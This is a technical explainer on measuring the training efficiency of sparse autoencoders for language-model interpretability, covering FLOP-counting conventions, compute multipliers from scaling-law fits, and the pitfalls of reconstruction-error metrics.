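# Choosing the quality measure when comparing the training efficiency of sparse autoencoders

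## What a sparse autoencoder is and what its training costs

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to rewrite a language model's internal activity as a short list of units, each of which a person has some hope of naming. Training one for a large model takes a lot of compute, and researchers keep proposing methods (new architectures, faster code, lower-precision arithmetic) meant to produce an equally good SAE with less. A claimed saving is meaningful only if the SAEs being compared reach the same quality score, because anyone can cut compute tenfold by stopping after a tenth of the data. The field has several such scores, and they don't always agree, so a method can appear to save compute by one score and to need more by another.

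### The network

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, it holds a vector of $d$ numbers for each token, called the activation. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model still commonly used to test SAEs, $d$ is 768. Models seem to represent many more concepts than they have dimensions by giving each concept a direction and letting the directions overlap. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to undo this overlap by rebuilding each activation as a sum of a few directions chosen from a much larger learned dictionary.

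Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, give the version that much of the later efficiency work takes as its baseline:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$$

Here $x$ is the activation and $W_{\text{enc}}$, the encoder, is a matrix with $n$ rows. The network subtracts a learned offset $b_{\text{pre}}$ from $x$ and takes the dot product of the result with each row, which gives $n$ numbers called pre-activations. TopK keeps the $k$ largest and sets the rest to zero. Each remaining number scales one column of the decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$, and the sum of the scaled columns, plus the offset, is the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training adjusts both matrices to reduce the squared distance between $x$ and $\hat{x}$.

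A latent is one encoder row together with its decoder column. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), the report on Google's public collection of SAEs for its Gemma 3 models, uses this term to distinguish the learned unit from a "feature", a concept that the language model itself supposedly represents. The experimenter chooses the number of latents, $n$, which is called the autoencoder's width. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, stresses that the width is a different quantity from the number of features in the model, which nobody knows. The single-layer SAEs in the Gemma collection have between about 16,000 and about a million latents.

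An older design replaces TopK with a ReLU, which only sets negative numbers to zero, and adds a penalty to the loss to keep most latents off:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The penalty grows with the size of the latents as well as their number, so it also pushes the active ones below their best values. Two other designs are common. JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold and sets values below it to zero. BatchTopK keeps the largest values across a batch of tokens, so a complicated token can use more latents than a simple one.

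L0 is the average number of active latents per token. With TopK, it equals $k$ by construction. With ReLU or JumpReLU, it depends on training, and the experimenter controls it only indirectly, through the penalty.

In large autoencoders, many latents stop firing during training and then receive almost no gradient that could revive them. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead once it has not fired for 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, they found that up to 90% of latents were dead. They initialize the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and add a second loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct the remaining error. With both measures, only 7% of latents were dead in their largest autoencoder, which has 16 million latents and was trained on GPT-4 activations. The extra loss term adds about 10% to the compute, which is probably worthwhile because the encoder computes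 a dot product for every latent, even the dead ones.

### Where the compute goes

*Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (Mudide, Engels and colleagues, 2024) breaks a training step into six main computations: two forward passes, through the encoder and the decoder, and four gradients, for the encoder weights, the decoder weights, the latents and the offset. In a naive program, each is a multiplication by a full matrix with $n \times d$ entries.

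The usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point multiplication or addition. Take the main setting of that paper, GPT-2 small with 24,576 latents, which is 32 times the activation's 768 dimensions. Every entry of the encoder matrix costs one multiplication and one addition per token, so the encoder's forward pass comes to

$$2 \times 768 \times 24{,}576 \approx 37.7 \text{ million FLOPs per token.}$$

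With $k = 32$, the decoder has to combine only 32 columns:

$$2 \times 768 \times 32 \approx 49{,}000 \text{ FLOPs per token.}$$

The encoder therefore uses 768 times as much compute as the decoder. This difference is hard to avoid, because finding the 32 largest latents requires computing all 24,576.

Most of the gradient computation can skip inactive latents, as the decoder does. Gao and colleagues wrote GPU routines, known as sparse kernels, that do this in the decoder pass and in the gradients for the decoder, the latents and the encoder. For the offset's gradient, they sum over the batch first, then multiply by the encoder matrix once per batch instead of once per token. The encoder's forward pass is then the only large dense operation, which in theory reduces compute by up to six times, and they found that this pass takes up much of the compute in practice. Many efficiency methods therefore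 target the encoder. In *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders*, for example, Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) compute a smaller set of projections and combine them in pairs, so that a group of eight projections yields sixteen latents.

Papers count FLOPs in different ways. Kurochkin and colleagues report only the forward pass and count a multiplication and its addition as one operation. Mudide and colleagues count the whole training step and treat all six products as dense, ignoring the sparse kernels. These conventions give very different figures for the same TopK autoencoder.

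| What the count covers (768 dimensions, 24,576 latents, k = 32) | FLOPs per token |
|---|---|
| Forward pass, multiply-add counted once (Kurochkin and colleagues) | 18.9 million |
| Forward pass, multiply-add counted as two | 37.8 million |
| Full training step with sparse kernels (Gao and colleagues) | about 38 million |
| Full training step, everything dense (Mudide and colleagues) | 226 million |

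The first and last rows differ by a factor of twelve for the same network. Differences in counting do little harm within a single paper, where both methods are counted the same way, but across papers they can be larger than any claimed saving.

### The language model's share

These figures exclude the compute needed to run the language model, which produces the activations the SAE trains on. A forward pass takes about two FLOPs per parameter per token, the standard rule that *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) also uses. GPT-2 small has about 85 million parameters in its twelve layers, and SAE researchers usually read its activations at layer 8, which Gao and colleagues place three quarters of the way through. Running the model to that point takes about 127 million FLOPs per token, not counting the operations attention uses to mix tokens, which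 is more than three times the compute of the encoder pass.

Suppose a technique cuts the autoencoder's own arithmetic by a factor of ten. With sparse kernels and each activation used once, total compute falls from about 165 million FLOPs per token to about 131 million, a reduction by a factor of only 1.26.

*Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) describes two ways to reduce this share. The language model can stop at the layer of interest, which halves the compute needed to produce activations for a middle layer. Several autoencoders can also train on the same activations, which divides that compute by the number of autoencoders. If six autoencoders share activations in the GPT-2 example, the tenfold trick reduces total compute by a factor of about 2.4. Karvonen estimates that a training method can need up to 48 times as much compute for its activations if it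 can't use either saving and also needs a second forward pass and a backward pass through the language model. The extra passes account for a factor of 4, running the full model for a factor of 2, and not sharing activations for a factor of 6.

The split of compute between the autoencoder and the language model also depends on the language model's size. On Gemma-2-2B, where $d$ is 2,304, the encoder of a million-latent autoencoder takes about 4.8 billion FLOPs per token, while running the language model to its middle layer takes roughly 2 billion. The autoencoder uses most of the compute there, so a more efficient encoder helps much more. With very large models, just running the language model can be a serious engineering problem. Goodfire's *Interpretability infra at frontier scale* describes collecting activations from Kimi K2, which has to be split across eight GPUs to run.

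### FLOPs, hours, memory and tokens

Papers report the resources used in training as FLOPs, number of training tokens, hours on a particular GPU, or memory, and the choice of measure can change which method looks efficient.

Token counts are the simplest to report. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) states its default budget as 500 million activation tokens, and Kurochkin and colleagues use 250 million for each side of their main comparison. An equal token budget equalizes the amount of data but ignores the compute used per token. It also doesn't show how quickly total compute grows with the autoencoder's width, $n$. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed to train to convergence on GPT-2 small rises roughly as $n^{0.6}$. Compute per token rises in proportion to $n$, so doubling the width about triples the total compute.

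Comparing by training steps can be misleading in the same way. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared the standard encoder with deeper ones on synthetic data where they knew the true answer. The deeper encoders with wider hidden layers learned faster per step, but when progress was plotted against total FLOPs, all the deeper encoders overtook the standard one at about the same point, whatever their width.

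People pay for training by the hour, but the number of hours depends on the hardware and on how good the code is. A run in *Aligned Training* (2026) takes about 13 minutes for 50 million tokens on one H100, a data-centre GPU. The blog post *Training a Sparse Autoencoder in < 30 minutes on 16GB of VRAM* reports 26 minutes for 300 million tokens of GPT-2 small on a much smaller machine, but this excludes the time to generate the activations, which the author had computed beforehand and stored remotely. At the post's rate of about 350 tokens per megabyte, the stored activations take up close to 0.9 terabytes. Gao and colleagues say that a naive implementation can run ten times slower than theirs at the largest scale, so a speed-up of that size over an unoptimised baseline might reflect only better programming.

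Memory limits how wide an autoencoder can be. Training has to hold the weights, their gradients and the state of the optimizer, and the usual optimizer, Adam, keeps two running averages for every weight. In the GPT-2 example, the weights and gradients each take about 150 megabytes at 32-bit precision, and Adam's averages take about 300. The pre-activations for a batch of 8,192 tokens take about 800 megabytes, more than all of these together. For an autoencoder with a million latents on Gemma-2-2B, *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?* (chanind-goodfire), a write-up from the interpretability company Goodfire, puts Adam's two averages at 36 GiB in full precision. The complete full-precision run does not fit on an 80 GB H100.

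### Matched comparisons

Comparing two training methods requires holding something fixed. A FLOP-matched comparison fixes the arithmetic per token, a width-matched comparison fixes the number of latents, and a time-matched comparison fixes the training time on the same hardware.

The Switch SAE shows how far the first two can diverge. Mudide and colleagues split the autoencoder into $N$ "experts", and a router sends each activation to one of them. In their FLOP-matched runs, every expert has the full 24,576 latents. With eight experts, the Switch SAE has 196,608 latents, but each token passes through only 24,576, so the arithmetic is roughly the same as for an ordinary TopK autoencoder. In their width-matched runs, the experts divide 24,576 latents among themselves. With 128 experts, each gets 192, and Mudide and colleagues estimate that this reduces the arithmetic by a factor of roughly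 128. That estimate leaves out the router, which is a tiny part of the whole network but, at 128 experts, makes up a quarter of the weights each token uses. Including the router in their formula lowers the factor to about 96. Using sparse kernels for both autoencoders would lower it further, because the decoder and gradient work for 32 active latents does not shrink as the number of experts grows.

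The right comparison depends on what the autoencoder is for. Gao and colleagues argue that the goal is to obtain the latents and that reconstruction is only a means to it. They consider it unfair to compare errors across widths, because a wider autoencoder has more directions to choose from and so reaches a low error more easily. Someone who wants as many latents as possible within a fixed budget could reasonably prefer to match FLOPs. With either comparison, finding how much compute a trick saves also requires converting the result into a compute multiplier, the factor by which the baseline's compute would have to grow to reach the trick's score.

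L0 has to stay fixed whichever comparison one picks. More active latents make reconstruction easier, and as $k$ approaches $d$ it becomes trivial. They also add almost no compute. In the GPT-2 example, going from 32 active latents to 64 adds 49,000 FLOPs to a forward pass of nearly 38 million, about 0.13%. A method that let its L0 drift upwards would therefore gain accuracy with almost no change in its compute figures, but the list of active latents for every token would be longer and less readable.

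Fixing L0 is easy for TopK but awkward for designs that learn their own thresholds. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* trains several architectures to the same L0 targets, 80 and 160. When a design misses its target, researchers train it at several sparsity levels and interpolate. Kurochkin and colleagues did this for JumpReLU by fitting a quadratic curve to the scores and reading off values at L0 of 32, 50 and 64. Without such a correction, runs can differ too much in L0 to compare. When chanind-goodfire trained one threshold-based design at three precision settings, with the same data and sparsity coefficient, the runs ended with 17, 70 and 86 active latents per token against a target of 100. The problem did not show in the training loss, and the write-up excludes that design from its comparison of reconstruction quality.

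### What "quality" can mean

After fixing compute, width and L0, we still have to choose a quality measure. McDougall and colleagues note that there is no consensus on a reliable metric for the quality of an SAE or its latents. The candidate metrics fall into a few families.

Reconstruction error measures how far $\hat{x}$ is from $x$. It takes almost no extra compute, since training minimises it anyway. Downstream loss measures how much worse the language model predicts the next token when the reconstruction replaces the real activation, so it weights errors by how much they harm prediction.

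Probing and intervention benchmarks use concepts that people have labelled in advance, such as the sentiment of a review. A probing test checks whether one or a few latents are enough to detect the concept. An intervention test switches latents off or changes their values, then checks whether the model's behaviour changes as intended and in no other way. SAEBench, the standard public suite, includes both.

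Explanation scores come closest to the original purpose. A language model writes a short description of what makes a latent fire, then the same model or another one uses the description to predict where the latent will fire in new text. These scores can be expensive to compute. Gao and colleagues considered using GPT-4 to check whether descriptions were too broad, but judged it extremely expensive and instead used a much cruder method that matches short patterns of tokens.

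## Turning a better score into a claim of saved compute

Researchers who test a training trick usually give it the same compute budget as the baseline and get a slightly better score, which is a gain in quality. To claim a compute saving, they have to estimate how much more compute the baseline would have needed to reach the same score. That estimate depends on how steeply the baseline improves with compute, which they can't determine from one pair of runs.

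### The compute multiplier

In many kinds of training, error falls roughly as a power of compute:

$$L(C) = e + a\,C^{-b}$$

Here $L$ is the baseline's error with compute $C$, $e$ is a floor that no amount of compute removes, $b$ sets how quickly the rest of the error shrinks, and $a$ is a scale constant. Suppose that at compute $C$ the baseline reaches $L$ and the trick reaches a lower error, $L'$. The baseline would reach $L'$ at some larger compute $C'$, where $L' = e + a\,C'^{-b}$. Solving both equations for compute and dividing one by the other cancels $a$:

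$$M = \frac{C'}{C} = \left(\frac{L - e}{L' - e}\right)^{1/b}$$

This ratio is the compute multiplier.

*Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026) applies the same step to methods for training language models, with tokens in place of FLOPs. It notes that the multiplier depends on extrapolation when the inferred budget exceeds the largest one measured for the baseline. This is always the case for a trick that beats the baseline at that largest budget.

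For sparse autoencoders, Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, fitted a curve to TopK runs on GPT-4 activations:

$$L = 0.09 + 0.056\,C^{-0.084}$$

$C$ is a fraction of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4, and $L$ is normalized MSE, the squared error divided by the error of always predicting the mean activation. At $C = 10^{-5}$ the curve gives an error of about 0.237. A trick that cuts this by 3%, to 0.230, is worth

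$$M = \left(\frac{0.1473}{0.1402}\right)^{1/0.084} \approx 1.8$$

The fraction of variance explained, which is one minus $L$, rises from 76.3% to 77.0%. A paper could correctly report this result as a gain of 0.7 percentage points in variance explained, a 3% reduction in error or a 1.8-fold saving in compute.

### When each step is more expensive

The formula assumes that both runs used the same compute. If they used the same number of steps instead, and the trick makes each step use $s$ times as much compute, the net saving is $M/s$.

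The Gated SAE is a good example. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, use one part of the encoder to decide which latents fire and another to estimate how strongly, so that the sparsity penalty no longer shrinks the active ones. Their training loss runs the decoder twice, which adds 50% to the compute of a training step. With $s = 1.5$, a Gated SAE on the GPT-4 curve would have to cut the error by about 2.1%, or half a point of variance explained, just to break even. A 3% cut would leave a net saving of 1.2 times. (They tested Gated SAEs on other, smaller models, so this only illustrates the arithmetic.)

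The value of $s$ also depends on which parts of training are counted. Rajamanoharan and colleagues say that total training time usually rises by much less than 50%, because generating activations or reading them from disk takes much of the time. In the earlier GPT-2 example, the language model accounts for 127 million of the 165 million FLOPs per token. Adding 50% to the autoencoder's 38 million raises the total by about 12%, so $s$ is about 1.12. If $s$ includes the language model's compute, the baseline curve has to include it too.

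"Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders" gives the baseline 50% more latents to equalize compute, and the Gated SAE still has better fidelity for a given L0 at every site tested. Because this comparison already accounts for the Gated SAE's overhead, dividing the result by 1.5 would count that overhead twice. The result shows that the Gated SAE is ahead at that budget, but not how much compute it saves. The baseline might also have done better with 50% more training instead of 50% more latents.

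### Shallow curves, noise and the floor

Because the exponent is only 0.084, doubling compute from $10^{-5}$ raises variance explained by only about 0.8 points, and a tenfold increase raises it by 2.6. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise observes that large multiples of compute can reduce a language model's loss only modestly. Converting a modest reduction in error into equivalent compute therefore gives a large multiple. If the exponent were 0.5, the same 3% cut in error would be equivalent to using 1.1 times the compute rather than 1.8.

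The calculation magnifies measurement error too. Differentiating the formula shows that a small error $\delta$ in the trick's score changes $M$ by a fraction of about

$$\frac{\delta}{b\,(L - e)}$$

At $C = 10^{-5}$, $1/(b(L-e))$ is about 81. An error of 0.001 in the score, or a tenth of a percentage point of variance explained, therefore changes the multiplier by about 8%, and an error of 1% of $L$ changes it by about 20%. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reports that the team was generally excited by any change that consistently lowered its loss by at least 1%. That loss is different from $L$, but on the GPT-4 curve a 1% reduction is equivalent to about 1.2 times the compute. Noise of the same size could produce or erase that gain, so it is important that the reduction is consistent.

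If a score hardly changes with compute, $b$ is close to zero and $1/b$ is very large, so the multiplier isn't useful. This happens with some probing scores.

The floor is harder to estimate than the slope. Gao and colleagues found that including a floor substantially improved their fits. The curve above has a floor of 0.09, but their separate fit for fully trained autoencoders gives about 0.20 with 32 active latents and 0.16 with 512. With unlimited compute, the two approaches should reach the same error for a given L0, so at least one floor is probably far from the true value. The table below shows how much the choice of floor matters. The curves in its columns all pass through the same point at $C = 10^{-5}$ with the same slope, and only the floor differs.

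| Cut in error | M with no floor | M with floor 0.09 | M with floor 0.16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 10% | 7.5 | 8.1 | 9.9 |
| 20% | 72 | 102 | about 380 |

The floor can change the claimed saving severalfold when the gain is large, but it barely matters when the gain is small, provided the local slope is right.

Leaving out the floor can also distort the slope. A straight line on logarithmic axes between $C = 10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$ gives an exponent of 0.059 instead of 0.084, and the 3% gain then converts to a compute factor of 1.7. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) reports this underestimate in its fits to 844 public autoencoders, which cover every layer of two Gemma 2 models. Most layers had only two widths available, too few to estimate a floor. The paper's curves plot error against width, not compute, but the exponent varied systematically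 from layer to layer, as did the floor at the six layers where it could be fitted. A curve measured at one layer is therefore a poor guide to how much compute a trick saves at another.

### The saving depends on the target

Researchers can also choose a target score and compare the compute each method needs to reach it. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) defines speed-up as the amount of a resource the baseline uses to reach the target divided by the amount the method uses. It points out that how far the claim applies depends on the choice of resource, target and baseline tuning.

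The target matters whenever the two curves have different shapes. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design for language models. With loss measured above the floor, the transformer had a 7.9-fold advantage at a target of 3.4 and a 29-fold advantage at a harder target of 2.5. Gundlach and colleagues therefore treat the gain as a function of compute instead of a single number. The advantage stays constant across targets only if both curves have the same floor and the same exponent. If the trick has a lower floor, its apparent saving grows without limit as the target approaches the baseline's floor. Savings from separate tricks also don't simply multiply. Gundlach and colleagues got a 21.7-fold gain by multiplying the individual gains of several changes, but only a 7.9-fold gain when they made the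 changes together.

Fitting each method separately can produce odd forecasts. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), separate fits for two language-model optimizers gave a floor of 1.73 for AdamW and 1.81 for Muon, and so predicted that Muon would fall behind AdamW at 7 billion parameters. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) proposes fitting the exponents once, on a reference method, and then fitting only the scaling factors for each other method. This is more stable, but it assumes that all methods share the same exponents.

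A sparse autoencoder study from November 2026 shows how much the definition of "the same quality" can matter. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, asked how many distinct activations an autoencoder needs if it can train on each of them repeatedly. They ran 96 configurations on Llama-3.1 8B, once each, and fitted the fraction of variance explained (EV) as

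$$\mathrm{EV} = E_\infty - A\,D^{-\alpha} - B\,N_{\text{eff}}^{-\beta}$$

$D$ is the width and $N_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of activations after a discount for repetition. The fitted ceiling $E_\infty$ is 0.76, and both exponents are about 0.48. According to the fit, training an autoencoder with 32,000 latents on sixteen passes over 40 million activations is equivalent to training it on roughly 440 million fresh activations.

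Koriagin and colleagues count a smaller set as good enough if EV stays within 0.005 of the best run. For that autoencoder, trained on 640 million activations in total, this tolerance allows a 16-fold reduction in storage. Halving the tolerance reduces the saving to 8-fold, and doubling it raises the saving to 32-fold. Doubling the whole training run, from 640 million to 1.28 billion activations, raised the best EV at this width by only 0.0007, far less than the tolerance, so training for half as long would also have been good enough by the same standard.

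The required number of activations also depends on how the tolerance is set. For mean squared error, they used 5% of the observed range instead of a fixed 0.005, and the required set doubled to 80 million activations, even though explained variance is only a rescaling of the same error.

These are savings in storage, and the compute saving is smaller. If generating an activation costs $C_{\text{gen}}$ and training on it costs $C_{\text{SAE}}$, using $U$ distinct activations for $N$ training examples reduces compute by a factor of

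$$\frac{N\,(C_{\text{gen}} + C_{\text{SAE}})}{U\,C_{\text{gen}} + N\,C_{\text{SAE}}}$$

With the GPT-2 costs from earlier, a 16-fold storage saving becomes a 3.6-fold compute saving. Koriagin and colleagues did not measure actual running time.

### Best for the budget, or fully trained

A trick can look valuable or useless depending on which of Gao and colleagues' two baseline curves it is compared with. L(C), the curve used above, gives the lowest error for a given amount of compute, whether or not the autoencoder has finished learning. L(N) gives the error of an autoencoder with a given number of latents once it has stopped improving. They call L(C) arguably unprincipled because it compares errors across widths, and they think that in practice training would ideally stop somewhere between the two.

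Batch size and gradient clipping, which caps the size of each update, affected L(C) substantially but had little effect on L(N). A trick that brings the autoencoder to the same end point sooner would likewise produce a multiplier on L(C) but no gain on L(N). In training to convergence, its only benefit would be that the autoencoder needs fewer tokens.

Training to convergence is expensive. On GPT-4 the number of tokens required grows roughly as $n^{0.65}$, slightly faster than on GPT-2 small, so an autoencoder with ten times the latents needs about 4.5 times the tokens and 45 times the compute. With 32 active latents, their fit for fully trained autoencoders reduces to

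$$L(n) \approx 0.20 + 1.49\,n^{-0.163}$$

At a million latents this gives an error of about 0.36. To cut that by 3%, the baseline would need about 1.5 times as many latents and about twice the compute to train to convergence. This is close to the factor of 1.8 from L(C), but the extra compute also produces an autoencoder with half a million more latents, which the researcher may have wanted anyway. Gao and colleagues did not have enough compute to train their largest autoencoder to convergence, so it is not on the L(N) curve.

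Mudide and colleagues plotted error against FLOPs for ordinary TopK autoencoders and for Switch autoencoders, which split the latents among experts. They found that the Switch version could often match the TopK error with about a tenth of the compute. When both were trained to convergence at equal width, the Switch version had higher error, though the gap narrowed as width grew. The researchers suspect this is because different experts have to learn copies of the same latent. Someone who wants low error on a fixed budget therefore gets most of the tenfold saving, but the saving is smaller if the goal is a given number of distinct latents.

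### Anthropic's combined loss

Anthropic's scaling curves instead use the autoencoder's whole training loss. In the 2024 update, this loss was the squared error plus five times the L1 penalty, which measures the total activation of the latents. Anthropic varied the number of latents and training steps in autoencoders for a four-layer transformer. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, did the same for Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. The loss fell approximately as a power of compute, and the best number of latents grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps. Anthropic published no exponents, so outsiders cannot compute a multiplier from these curves. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a switch to a JumpReLU design, with learning rate and training length still set by scaling laws, but it does not include the fits either.

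A combined loss treats a gain in sparsity and a gain in accuracy as interchangeable, at a rate the experimenter picks, so losses computed with different penalty weights are not comparable. Even with the weight fixed, two runs with nearly the same loss can differ in ways that matter to a user. Anthropic reports cases where halving the number of latents and training for twice as long, which takes the same compute, changed the squared error and the L1 term by less than 1% but reduced L0 by 30%. These runs nearly tie on the combined loss, but the longer run would probably have won clearly in a comparison at fixed L0.

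Templeton and colleagues call the loss a useful but imperfect proxy. One reason for caution is that about 65% of the 34 million latents in their largest run ended up dead, compared with 2% in their run with a million, even though they chose the larger run's training length to minimize the loss for the budget. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, describe a subtler problem. Some features may be curved surfaces rather than single directions, and adding latents can keep improving the approximation of a common one. If that improvement is slow enough compared with how quickly features become rare, the best allocation concentrates latents on the common features, and the loss keeps falling while the autoencoder discovers few new ones. A compute multiplier based on that loss would include the gains from approximating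 common features better.

### Reducing a whole frontier to one number

All of these calculations compare methods at one L0, or at one exchange rate between sparsity and error. A method usually produces a whole frontier, with a different error at each L0. The blog post *How to Better Report Sparse Autoencoder Performance* proposes fitting a curve to the frontier and reporting its parameters. It measures sparsity as $x = 1/\mathrm{L0}$ and the "performance hit" $h$ as the rise in language-model loss, scaled so that replacing the activation with its mean scores 1. The suggested curve is a Hill function, borrowed from biology:

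$$h = \frac{x^m}{K^m + x^m}$$

$K$ is the sparsity at which half the performance is lost, and $m$ controls the steepness. The curve passes through zero and levels off at 1, as the performance hit should, and it has only two parameters, so it can be fitted to a handful of autoencoders.

The reported improvement depends heavily on which curve is fitted. With a straight-line fit, the post puts Gated SAEs ahead of the baseline by a factor of about 2.7. In the Hill fits, Gated SAEs have a $K$ five to six times larger than the baseline's, but their smaller $m$ offsets much of the difference. With the post's parameters for the main activation stream, the formula gives the Gated SAE a performance hit 2.6 times smaller than the baseline's at an L0 of 10, but only 2.0 times smaller at an L0 of 50. Commenters on the post preferred to plot both axes on logarithmic scales, as scaling-law work does. Each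 of these ratios describes the trade-off between sparsity and fidelity at one budget. Converting any of them into saved compute would still require the baseline's frontier at several budgets.

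## Reconstruction error and variance explained

Reconstruction error is the usual quality measure in papers on training efficiency. Researchers report it in three closely related forms:

$$\text{MSE} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$$

$$\text{normalized MSE} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \mu \rVert_2^2}$$

$$\text{fraction of variance explained} = 1 - \text{normalized MSE}$$

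$\mathbb{E}$ is an average over tokens and $\mu$ is the mean activation. An autoencoder that always returned $\mu$ would have a normalized MSE of 1 and explain none of the variance.

*Aligned Training* defines explained variance this way. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) and Kurochkin and colleagues use the variance of the residual, $r = x - \hat{x}$, in place of its mean square. The two quantities differ by one term:

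$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert r \rVert_2^2 = \sum_j \mathrm{Var}(r_j) + \lVert \mathbb{E}[r] \rVert_2^2$$

Using the variance drops the last term, so an autoencoder's score would not fall if its reconstructions were all off by the same vector. The learned offset should keep that term small on text similar to the training data, so the two definitions probably agree closely in most papers.

### Why published figures are hard to compare

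Raw MSE depends on scaling choices unrelated to the autoencoder's quality. Bloom (2024) released autoencoders for GPT-2 Small's residual stream, the main activation vector that every layer reads and updates, in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*. In the forum discussion, another researcher, who had trained autoencoders on a smaller model, found that their MSE figures differed because Bloom's code divided the squared error by the variance of the activations in each batch and the other code didn't. Both programs also averaged the squared error over the activation's dimensions instead of summing it, as is usual. This reduced the reported errors by a factor of 768 for GPT-2 and 512 for the other model. The commenter concluded that people should maybe just report the percentage of variance explained.

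The normalization also affects training. Suppose every activation doubles in size, as can happen between an early layer and a late one. With Bloom's normalization, the squared-error term stays the same while the L1 penalty doubles, so sparsity counts for more in the loss. Without it, the squared error quadruples while the penalty only doubles, so sparsity counts for less. Two people using the same penalty weight can therefore get different L0s as well as different errors.

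A constant factor in the MSE doesn't affect comparisons within a single study. It multiplies the baseline's error, the trick's error and the floor equally, so it cancels out of the compute multiplier. It also cancels out of normalized MSE if the code treats the numerator and denominator the same way. But the factor can differ between papers, which makes their raw MSEs misleading to compare. Mudide and colleagues sum the squared error over dimensions, while the sample code in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues, 2025) averages over them. On Gemma-2-2B, summing would give an MSE 2,304 times larger than averaging for the same autoencoder.

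Unit-norm scaling is a bigger problem, because it changes how much each token counts. Gao and colleagues subtract from each activation the average of its own coordinates and then rescale it to length 1, before both training and evaluation. Take two activations of length 10 and 100, and suppose the reconstructions miss them by 5 and 10 respectively. If the mean activation is zero, the normalized MSE is

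$$\frac{5^2 + 10^2}{10^2 + 100^2} \approx 1.2\%$$

Rescaling both activations to length 1 changes the misses to 0.5 and 0.1 and the normalized MSE to 13%. The reconstructions are equally good in both calculations, but the long activation, which the autoencoder happens to reconstruct well, dominates the first.

Real language models have activations like this. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that a few extremely large values can put up to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. An autoencoder that reconstructs this direction accurately scores very well even if it reconstructs everything else poorly. In one case, an autoencoder explained 99.96% of the variance overall but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction. The paper's remedy is to remove the direction before training and add it back to the reconstruction. This cut the error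 on the remaining content by up to 33.9% at the same number of active latents, an improvement that would barely change an overall figure of 99.96%.

Even variance explained is therefore hard to compare across papers. For GPT-2 small's residual stream at layer 8, Bloom reports 92.6% with about 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65. Mudide and colleagues report 98.9% for a TopK autoencoder with 24,576 latents and an L0 of 64. Bloom's unexplained share is nearly seven times as large. Some of that gap must come from training, since Bloom used an L1 penalty and 300 million tokens while Mudide and colleagues used TopK and about 820 million. But the gap seems too large for those changes alone, and much of the rest could come from handling a few very large activations differently.

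### Why researchers use it anyway

Reconstruction error can be computed at every training step without labelled data or a second run of the language model. When a technique helps the optimizer, the improvement will usually appear in reconstruction error before it appears in other quality measures.

Reconstruction error also gives smoother scaling curves from a few runs than any other common measure, which makes it convenient for estimating compute multipliers, as with the OpenAI fits used earlier. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) gives an example for transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict a layer's output instead of reconstructing their own input. With the number of active latents fixed, normalized MSE was proportional to the width to the power $-0.16$, so doubling the width lowered it by about 11%. Doubling the number of active latents at fixed width lowered it by about 9%.

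### Why lower error can be misleading

The 11% gain from doubling the width also illustrates why Gao and colleagues called comparisons across widths "arguably unprincipled". A wider autoencoder has a looser bottleneck, which accounts for some of the improvement in error. An ordinary TopK autoencoder with 24,576 latents has about $2^{349}$ possible sets of 32 active latents, and one with 196,608 latents has about $2^{445}$.

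Gao and colleagues also consider an infinitely wide autoencoder, which could have a latent for every possible activation and switch on only the matching one. Its error would be zero and its L0 would be 1, a perfect score on both measures, but it would be a lookup table with no structure. Allowing only one active latent is less absurd at ordinary widths, where it amounts to clustering. O'Neill and colleagues cite earlier work on vision models in which K-means clustering beat SAEs on quantitative interpretability scores. The infinite case shows that the trade-off between error and sparsity can't be the whole goal, but we can't infer from it at what width the measure stops being useful.

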